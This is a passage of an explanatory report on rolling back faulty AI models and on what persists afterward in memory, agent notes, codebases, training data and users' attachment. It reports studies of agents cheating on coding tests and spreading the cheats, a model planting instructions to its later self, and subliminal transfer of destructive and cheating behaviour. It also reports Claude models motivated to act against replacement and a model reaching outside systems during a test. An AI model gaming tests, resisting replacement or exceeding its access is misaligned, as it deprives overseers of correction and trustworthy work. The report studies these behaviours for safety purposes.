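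| People's beliefs and decisions | A quarrel that the model encouraged | Telling the person, though some decisions are final |

### Conversations, memory and people

After a rollback, a conversation that began with the faulty model still contains that model's answers, and the restored model processes them as if they were its own. A user can avoid this by starting a new chat, unless the product has saved something from the old chat in its memory. To clean the memory, the developer has to know which version wrote each entry.

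Agents on long tasks also write summaries of their work so they can continue later. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that OpenAI disclosed 27 cases in which an unreleased model, during training, effectively planted instructions to its later self in these summaries. A restored model that picked up such a task would read the same instructions.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how far a bad habit carries over from one task to another. Agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The rules forbade code written just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted.

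Some agents then got a second problem with no teammates' work to copy. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weights were the same in every group, so the increase in rule-breaking came from the conversation, and starting a new one removed most of it.

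This suggests that a sound model can continue a fault it finds in its context, although Vaid did not test rollback directly, since he never replaced a faulty model with a sound one. Labelling bad work as withdrawn may not be enough to stop this. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%, and Vaid did not test deleting the cheat from the record. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the test was wrong all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

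Effects on people are harder to remove. If the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 encouraged someone to send an angry message, the rollback could not unsend the message. Changes in people's opinions can also partly persist for weeks, as they did in the persuasion experiments. A developer can publish a correction, but people who took flattery for an impartial opinion may not realise that it applies to them. Writing directly to the affected users would reach more of them.

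### Actions outside the model

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Engineers can restore the agent's knowledge from a saved copy, but reversing a change in the world takes a second action.

Database engineers organise such reversals using a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a way to split a long job into small steps and pair each one with a compensating operation that undoes it. If an agent books a hotel room, the compensating operation is to cancel it. Cancelling only partly undoes the booking if the hotel charges a fee, and no operation can undo sending a confidential document to a stranger. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit permission for those that cannot be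 undone. It also warns that one agent's work is difficult to reverse when several agents have been changing the same systems.

A reversible action may be reversible only for a limited time. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that a common set of labels for agents' tools leaves out how to reverse an action, who has the authority to do it, what it costs and how long it remains possible. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, an administrator can easily restore one during that period, but nobody can afterward. A team that notices a fault late can therefore undo less of the damage.

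Researchers have paid little attention to what remains after an agent is rolled back. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. It recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that engineers who find a bad record can list everything that followed from it.

### OpenAI's goblins

Training data can carry a fault into future models. In the best-documented case, a fairly harmless one, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training.

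ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described a playful, wise mentor. OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this style, but the reward also tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or a gremlin. OpenAI later compared answers that contained these words with answers to the same problems that didn't, and found this bias in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

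OpenAI first saw the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response used the word about 78 times as often as any other ChatGPT response.

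The other third of the mentions came from answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI gave the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt during training. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so rewarding one can change the other.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general rule for how training spreads a trait that nobody meant to reward:

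Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *T* is the share of answers that show the trait, *s* is 1 if an answer shows it and 0 otherwise, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. Suppose 2% of answers mention a goblin, and a training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely because they are livelier. The share rises to 3%, even though the developer wanted only liveliness. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the final test.

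OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen a habit and carry it into later models. A model rewarded for creature metaphors uses them more often. Some of its answers then become fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on those examples learns the habit. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

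OpenAI used four remedies, which acted on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Effect | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring Nerdy in mid-March 2026 | Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell | The habit in the weights |
| Removing the reward | Later training no longer encourages the habit | Models already trained with the reward |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Later models see fewer examples | GPT-5.5, which was already in training |
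| Adding a line to the prompt in Codex | Discouraged the habit in Codex | The habit in GPT-5.5's weights |

Mentions of creatures rose again in GPT-5.5, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's staff noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex. According to The Decoder, a line in the prompt told the model to leave creatures out unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

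Retiring the Nerdy setting was a rollback, and it worked for the responses that had used the setting. It could not remove the examples already in GPT-5.5's training data. Rolling GPT-5.5 back to GPT-5.4 would have restored a model with the same habit. OpenAI doesn't report a training run that differed only in its fine-tuning data, so readers can't tell from its account how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from those examples and how much came from the reward.

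Training a new model on an older model's outputs does not always strengthen the older model's traits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as sycophancy and trained each new model on the previous one's outputs. In ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the outputs were documents instead of chats, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same weights to prefer the model's own answers, and this growth mostly disappeared when they restarted each round from the original model. A developer can therefore limit growth by restarting from a clean model, but the trait may still persist.

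### Traits that pass through a filter

OpenAI could filter out goblins because it could search for the word. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a trait passes between models through data that doesn't mention the trait. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains words and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often develops the same preference.

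In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated this step ten times, each time training a fresh copy of the original model on numbers from the previous student. The original model never named owls in its answers about animals, and the first teacher always did. The rate was 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait. A model could therefore pass a behavioural test and still carry a trait from a withdrawn predecessor.

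Harmful behaviors can pass in the same way. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained an agent to delete things and then had it perform harmless tasks. They discarded every record that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest. When a task allowed either a destructive or a milder action, the student chose the destructive one first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a student on number lists from a model they had steered to cheat at chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, it learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which ordinary text does not include.

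These experiments show that a keyword filter can't guarantee clean training data, but a withdrawn model won't necessarily contaminate its successors. The students learned only from their teacher's output, whereas a developer's training data usually comes from many sources, and Vo and colleagues leave open whether a trait survives when sources are mixed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A company meets that condition if it post-trains one base model repeatedly. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using the common, cheaper method of training a small add-on.

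A developer can reduce the risk by recording which model version wrote each training example. After a rollback, the developer can exclude every example the faulty version wrote, whatever the text contains.

### A week of edits to a shared codebase

Suppose a company's coding agent gets a new model on Monday. The model sometimes writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The agent makes 200 changes to a codebase it shares with human programmers and other agents, and 20 of those changes contain such code. The following Monday, someone notices and the company restores the old model.

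| Item | After the model rollback | Separate repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's future edits | The old model writes them | None, if the old model was sound |
| The 200 changes | Still in the codebase | Review or reverse each one |
| Colleagues' work that relies on them | May still depend on faulty code | Retest, and rewrite where necessary |
| Software already released to customers | Still running the faulty code | Roll back that software too |
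| Deleted files | Still missing | Restore from backup, if one exists |
| Messages saying that a bug was fixed | Still misleading their readers | Send corrections |
| Passwords the agent exposed | Still usable by anyone who saw them | Replace them |
| The agent's notes and saved instructions | The old model reads them | Delete those written that week |
| Records kept for training | Available to later models | Exclude that week's records |

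Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so the company could restore the whole codebase to its state before the new model arrived, but that would also discard a week of everyone else's work. Reversing only the agent's 200 changes would discard 180 good changes along with the 20 cheats, and may break later code that uses them. If reviewers instead examine each change, catching 90% of the cheats and wrongly rejecting 5% of the good changes, two cheats remain and nine good changes are lost.

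The two remaining cheats matter because other agents may copy them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated on programming tests, then showed the models' code to agents that used other models. Each of those agents passed its own code to the next in a chain. On hard problems, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheater was gone. This experiment is closer to a rollback than Vaid's because the source of the fault was no longer present.

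Hu and colleagues also derive when such cheating grows. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the code that passes the tests by about

*R* = *kθ*/*u*

where *k* is the number of earlier solutions an agent reads, *θ* is the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them does, and *u* is the probability that it passes the tests when none of them does. With illustrative values of *k* = 5, *θ* = 5% and *u* = 50%, *R* is 0.5, so the share halves each round. If the problems are harder and *u* is only 10%, *R* is 2.5 and the cheating spreads. The company should therefore check the hardest parts of the codebase first, where agents have few honest solutions to copy.

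Saved instructions need particular care because agents may reuse them on unrelated tasks. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that instructions distilled from harmless past work led one Qwen model to act unsafely more often than the original records of that work did. Instructions that the faulty model wrote could be worse. Because the restored model will read whatever the faulty one left behind, the company should delete those instructions and finish reviewing the code before the restored agent resumes work.

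## Personality and attachment to a version

Users notice that a rollback changes the personality of the model they talk to, even if the company repairs everything the faulty model left behind. Some users will have preferred the withdrawn model.

### What personality means in a model

A model's personality is the set of tendencies that appear in its answers whatever the subject, including tone, warmth, habits of wording and layout, and how readily it disagrees with the user. Suppose someone asks two versions whether to leave a job and open a bakery. Both mention the rent, the early hours and the lack of savings, but one begins by praising the idea and the other begins with the lack of savings. The answers would score equally on a test of factual accuracy, but the user might feel that two different characters had written them.

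People rarely notice when engineers replace a server program, because the new program is supposed to return the same page as the old one. A model's style, however, is part of its output, and regular users have adapted to it over thousands of sentences. For example, they have learned which prompts produce the kind of draft they like.

Developers often change a model's personality without changing its name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant soon after its release to sound more natural and use fewer long bulleted lists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced an updated version under the existing name, so someone who says they liked "GPT-5.6" may mean either version.

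Users experience a rollback as another such update, usually with less warning. People who liked the withdrawn version lose it, and those who joined while it was running have never used the older version that replaces it.

### Good for whom, and by what measure

Engineers can often confirm that an old server program is a known-good version by checking that it still works, but whether they judge an old model's personality to be good depends on which users they ask, what they measure and when they measure it.

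OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days because some subscribers missed it. The restored model was worse than GPT-5 on two of OpenAI's safety measures. It had scored much worse on the company's sycophancy test, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI also described lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements.

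OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o repeatedly, so it wasn't a single version. Outside developers could use the later GPT-4o only through an alias, which OpenAI removed in February 2026. Wu reports that the newest fixed snapshot still available dated from November 2024. A developer returning to GPT-4o would therefore get an older model than the one ChatGPT users had protested losing.

The choice also gets harder as time passes. Two months after a developer replaces version A of a chatbot with version B, half of its ten million users might have adapted to B and written prompts that suit it, while the other half still miss A. Rolling back would take away a version that five million people like, but staying with B would leave the other five million missing A. The developer could run both, but the problem would return when it retired one of them. No option would return all ten million to their original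 position, because half of them have since adapted to B.

If only one user in ten had adapted to B after its first week, a rollback then would have upset one million people instead of five million. After a year, most of those who missed A may have adapted or left. A rollback therefore disrupts the fewest users soon after an update, before evidence of delayed harm is available.

### The Replika update

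Some of the most detailed evidence about these reactions comes from Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic role play without telling users. Companions that had joined in before now replied, "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February go back to the original version.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report five studies of users' attachment to AI companions. They argue that such an update hurts because of identity discontinuity, the feeling that the companion is no longer the same one.

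One study analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the update to 141 per day after it. People were also posting four times as much, so the share of posts that were negative rose less sharply, from about 25% to 38%. There was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the removal is the likely cause. Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

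An automatic classifier labelled the posts by emotion, and it made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion. The most devoted users are probably overrepresented too, because the data came from forums for Replika users.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. Participants imagined that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. The researchers also told half of them that they could return to the original. Everyone rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn.

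| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the earlier version lowered mourning for the cold companion by about 12 points, a little over a quarter of the increase the coldness had caused. When the companion had not changed, the same option nearly doubled mourning. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. A developer that offers to reverse every small update could therefore cause some of the worry it wants to prevent.

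Improvements can also feel like a loss. In another experiment, with 302 companion users, average mourning was 13.9 when the update changed nothing and 21.4 when the companion became better at understanding language. It reached 40.0 when the companion could also talk to thousands more people at once and be in love with hundreds of them. A rollback that makes a model better may therefore upset some people, though better language understanding alone had only a small effect.

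Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence of cause than the Reddit posts, but the updates were imaginary and nobody went back to an old companion. People who use a chatbot mainly for work may also react less strongly.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. When it was removed in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow".

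Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The evidence is an association between the words people used, so it can't establish that the loss of choice caused the protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each. They show what committed protesters objected to, but not how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users agreed.

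Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but they all use the same hashtag. It therefore gives a fuller account of the protesters' reasons without showing how common their view is.

Users also disagreed about what was wrong with GPT-5. The Japanese and English comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include one from a person who had "cried all morning" over a lost friend and another complaining that the new model reasoned poorly and contradicted itself. Engineers can test the second complaint as a possible regression.

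*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint about coldness through a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and found no change in empathy. If the measure was sound, users were reacting to something else, perhaps an unfamiliar style or the removal of the earlier model. But a clinical scale could miss differences in tone that matter to regular users.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This is better evidence of demand than a hashtag, but the user total may include many people who could not select GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users, for example, would be 100,000 people. The figure also doesn't measure how much those people would lose.

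### The announced retirement of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). It plans to retire the model from ChatGPT on 23 December and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026). GPT-5.6 will have been in ChatGPT for 167 days, about a quarter as long as GPT-4o.

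Users have again protested a model's retirement. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans consider the replacement, GPT-6.2 Sol, inferior and describe the change as painful. Some people evidently become attached to a model within six months, but the complaints don't show how many, or whether GPT-6.2 Sol is worse at the tasks they care about. Some of them may have run into negative flips, where the new model gets something wrong that the old one got right.

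OpenAI could run a blind comparison to test whether people who oppose a model's retirement prefer its answers to those of its replacement. Volunteers would send their usual requests and choose between unlabelled answers from the two models. If people who oppose the retirement pick the new model's answers as often as the old one's, they probably object to the change more than to the new model. If they consistently pick the old model's, the retirement has deprived them of answers they prefer. The test should cover whole conversations, because warmth and familiarity may not show in a single answer.

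### Remedies and their effect on a later safety rollback

Developers can make losing a version easier for users, but some of these measures interfere when a fault requires a quick rollback. Users' attachment is also an obstacle. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that tuning a model for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. Resistance may therefore be strongest when the fault is the trait users love. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic April 2025 update after a few days, before most people had time to get used to it.

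The main cost of advance notice is keeping the old model running until its retirement date. OpenAI gave users 15 days before retiring GPT-4o and about a month for GPT-5.6. Anthropic gave developers two months for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Notice gives people time to adjust their prompts and save their work, but the reaction to GPT-5.6's retirement suggests that it doesn't prevent distress. It can also make a safety rollback harder if users come to expect it every time, because engineers can't leave a dangerous model running for another two weeks. A company that promises notice should state in advance that safety faults are an exception.

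Notices must also make clear what they cover. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told users that the GPT-6 rollout "does not retire older selectable models". Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 as part of the move to GPT-6.2. The earlier statement was about the GPT-6 rollout, but a subscriber could easily have read it as a promise to keep GPT-5.6.

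Letting users choose a version directly addresses the complaint that Lai describes, but it requires running more models. Most people may not use the option. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that users largely ignored the model switcher. It also helps with a safety rollback, because an earlier version is already running and engineers can move traffic to it at once. But changing the default won't move everyone. When GPT-6 arrived, ChatGPT moved people who had selected "Latest" and kept those who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 on that version. If GPT-5.6 had a dangerous fault, engineers would also have to override those explicit choices, and the people who made them are probably the most attached to it.

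Personality presets let users change the tone without switching models. OpenAI added styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and cited these improvements when it retired GPT-4o. Presets can be much cheaper than extra models because they can all use the same weights. They can also make a rollback less disruptive for users by keeping the tone familiar when the model changes. This works only if the preset produces a similar tone on both versions, so a developer should test it on both. The developer should also test the warmest settings for sycophancy, since they may bring back the fault that a rollback removed.

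A longer overlap, such as the three months OpenAI allowed for ChatGPT's previous default in 2026, lets people move when they are ready. It also keeps the older version available for a rollback, but running that version continues to use computing capacity. A long overlap is a poor remedy when the older model is the unsafe one, because the users who depend on it most will probably stay until the last day.

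In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models after retirement, to interview each model about its own retirement, and to record its preferences. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model and the possible welfare of the models themselves. Anthropic also reported that in tests some Claude models were motivated to take misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

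The commitments don't guarantee continued access, although Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, so they offer little immediate comfort to someone who misses a retired Claude model. They do help with a later safety rollback, because the old weights will still exist. Storing weights costs far less than running a model, but engineers who need a retired model in an emergency would still have to find chips to run it on, as well as its old prompt and settings.

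## Who decides on a rollback, and what must be ready

A company can keep an old model's weights, prompt and the chips to run it, and still leave a faulty model in service because nobody has clear authority to withdraw it. The five conditions for a working rollback are mostly technical, but someone also has to decide that the fault is serious enough to justify a rollback and order it. Software teams prepare for this with a playbook, a written plan they agree on in advance.

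### The rollback playbook

A good software rollback playbook has five parts. Engineers choose the triggers in advance, for example a canary error rate that stays at twice the control group's for five minutes. A named person, usually the engineer on call, can order the rollback without asking permission. The team has practised the procedure, and it reverses the release before looking for the cause. Afterwards it reviews the incident without blame, since people who expect punishment tend to hide mistakes and delay rollbacks.

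When the signal is a judgement about a model's behaviour, a trigger needs a definition of the fault, a grader and a sample size. The team should set these before the release, when nobody has a result to defend. For example, a team might decide to roll back if flattering answers become significantly more common, and to grade enough answers to detect a rise from 10% to 13%. By the sample-size rule for canaries, that takes about 1,800 answers per group. For the most severe faults, a single confirmed case may have to be enough to trigger a rollback. No list of triggers will cover every fault. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The playbook should therefore also state who must respond to a tester's written concern, and how soon.

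A program can act on an error count, but a person has to judge a model's behaviour, and that person may have an interest in the result. A manager with a target for daily users shouldn't decide alone whether to withdraw a model that keeps users coming back. Making a rollout easier to stop than to restart also helps. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker could pull to stop the production line. It also describes how AstraZeneca paused a Covid-19 vaccine trial because a participant had fallen ill, whether or not the vaccine was to blame. The company needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. An AI company could similarly let any safety researcher on duty pause a rollout, but allow only a more senior group to resume it.

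In a practice run, engineers have to restore the old model's prompt, settings and serving software along with its weights, and check that the right version is answering. The team should also rehearse the decision to roll back. Decision-makers can read the same answers from a past incident, decide separately whether to roll back, and then discuss the cases where they differ. Even the clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI often disagreed, so a company should expect its managers to disagree too.

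Reversing the change first is still a good default, especially when the suspected cause is a prompt or setting that engineers can restore in minutes. Replacing the weights takes longer and may not help. Older weights would not have fixed Claude's serving faults of August 2025, and the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic. A team can check whether the older model would help by sending the prompts that produced bad answers to both models, several times each, on the same servers. If the old model does just as badly, engineers should examine what the two models share or consider an even earlier version. The check needs a time limit, perhaps half an hour, because users remain at risk while it runs.

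Logs usually show what went wrong after a crash, but people may disagree about whether keeping a flattering model was a mistake, and the right answer will look more obvious in hindsight than it did at the time. The team should therefore save the graded answers, the testers' comments and the reasons for the decision. It should review unnecessary rollbacks the same way it reviews late ones, because if a false alarm damages someone's career, the next person will wait for more evidence.

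### A decision rule for rollbacks

A company can write some of these choices as a formal rule, as Sadeghian and colleagues did for prediction models that become less accurate as the world changes. Their system retrains a model only if a detector has found a change, the correct answers have arrived for at least 70% of the cases in the training window, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If the detector has found a change but either of the other conditions isn't met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

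A retrained model first gets 20% of the cases, until the correct answers to 300 of them have arrived. It then gets all of them until 600 more answers have arrived, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The system rolls back at either stage for any of three reasons:

- The new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin.
- The incoming data look corrupt.
- The new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer.

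The last check catches a new model that beats a failing old one but is still useless.

A new model that passes both stages must also clear a final test:

*z* = (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number of gains, cases that only the new model got right, and *b* is the number of negative flips, cases that only the old model got right. The new model stays if *z* is at least 1. With 60 gains and 40 negative flips, *z* is 2 and the new model stays. With 52 gains and 48 negative flips, *z* is 0.4 and the old model is restored. This is a low bar, since a new model that was no better than the old one would still pass about 16% of the time.

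After a rollback, the system blocks further retraining for a period that depends on the cause. If the data were corrupt, the block lasts until the data look clean or a long time limit expires. If the new model was simply worse, the block is shorter, and the system can end it early if the old model's accuracy collapses.

Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that this system would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies. Their tests did not support that, because policies that simply retrained usually did better when retraining took few resources. On a stream with subtly corrupted data, which the researchers had built to show the value of rollback, the system rolled back but still did worse than those policies.

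The models in these tests were mostly small decision trees, and the rule assumes that the correct answer eventually becomes known. When a chatbot advises someone to leave a job, there may never be a correct answer to compare with, only a grader's opinion. One part of the rule, deciding beforehand to keep the old model when the evidence is unclear, would still suit a language model's playbook.

### Deployment corrections

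In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues made an early attempt to plan for dangerous faults in AI models that have already been released. They found very little public work on the subject and borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity. Their "deployment corrections" are restrictions a developer can place on a model already in use, ranging from blocking one user to shutting the model down.

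| Correction | Example | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block accounts that misuse the model | The full model for everyone else |
| Limit access | Cap the number of prompts per hour | The full model, at a lower volume |
| Restrict abilities | Filter out answers that contain viral genome sequences | The model without that ability |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | The model for other purposes |
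| Shut down | Remove the model from the market | Nothing, unless a fallback is ready |

O'Brien and colleagues treat an earlier model as one possible fallback for customers who lose the current one, along with ordinary software and human staff. They do not make rollback a separate category. They also point out that a developer may not know whether the earlier model is safe, and may have to withdraw several versions at once.

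In one example of a trigger, the developer calls an emergency meeting if there is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Customers whose work is critical to safety keep the current model, because losing it suddenly could also lead to deaths. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem. Some corrections have to be automatic because there is no time for a meeting. For example, a filter must stop a pathogen design before the user receives it.

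O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to shut models down as more products came to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. Later events are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 after users who were attached to it protested. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but export controls forced the decision, and the model had been out for only three days.

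### What companies commit to after a release

Published safety policies concentrate on the decision to release a model, which is a different problem from withdrawing one that millions of people already use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment. METR describes these as commitments to stop if a dangerous ability emerges before adequate safeguards are ready.

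Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

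The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in limited scenarios, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. In other cases, the company would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any deployment plans that follow from it. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. This schedule is too slow for an emergency. Anthropic says a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework,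 covers how it responds to safety incidents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closer to a playbook. It describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess reports from automatic monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. Response teams contain the incident if necessary and look for its root cause, and the company may hold a retrospective. But the framework doesn't mention rollback, what would trigger it or who could order it. The internal plan may contain these details. Before a release, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations about safeguards and the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

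Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to less after release. The company states that it "may" update its safeguards and risk assessments based on what it learns from monitoring. An "appropriate governance function" reviews important changes to its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, but the framework doesn't identify who that is. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

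Companies can also act without a specific commitment. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But pausing training doesn't take a working product away from customers, so it is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would withdraw a released model.

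### Capacity, dependence and open weights

A company that has decided to roll back and kept the old model intact may still not have enough chips to run it for everyone at once. Suppose a service uses 1,000 servers, and engineers can switch 50 at a time to the old model without overloading the rest. If each round takes 20 minutes, the rollback takes almost seven hours. Keeping an extra 100 servers always running the old model would increase the cost by a tenth and let the company move a tenth of its traffic back immediately, perhaps starting with the riskiest conversations, such as those that a classifier flags for self-harm.

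The old model may also need more computation per answer. If it needs one and a half times as much, the original 1,000 servers can handle only two-thirds of the usual traffic. The company would have to ration access, perhaps with a cap on prompts per hour, or decide beforehand which customers get the old model first.

Retirement schedules create a similar problem. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about a month's notice before retiring GPT-5.6. If the replacement caused a harm that took two months to appear, the old model would already be gone from ChatGPT. A company can reduce this risk by keeping each retired model ready to run until long tests of its replacement have produced results.

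A rollback can also disrupt businesses that build on a model, because their prompts and programs may suit only one version. For a company that has rewritten its prompts for the new model, a rollback is in effect an untested update, and it could break software that expects the new model's output format. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers put their right to restrict or withdraw a model into contracts, and agree on fallbacks with customers whose work is critical to safety. Customers also have to test the fallback with their own prompts, since the developer doesn't know what their software requires.

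Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google resell access to some models and manage their own schedules for adding and retiring versions, so a developer's rollback may reach some customers later than others. Anthropic's postmortem of the 2025 serving faults reports that the corrected router was in place on its own services and Google's cloud by 16 September, and on Amazon's by 18 September. The two-day gap made little difference because the fault affected few of Amazon's requests, but a similar gap could matter if a fault were dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on emergency procedures with any partner that holds a copy of the weights.

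No such agreement can cover weights that a developer has published. Anyone can copy them, run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The developer can release a corrected version and ask hosting sites to delete the faulty one, but it can't make people stop using copies they already have. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposal for this reason. Developers of open models have to rely on tests before release, without rollback as a second safeguard.

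### How outside developers can check an update

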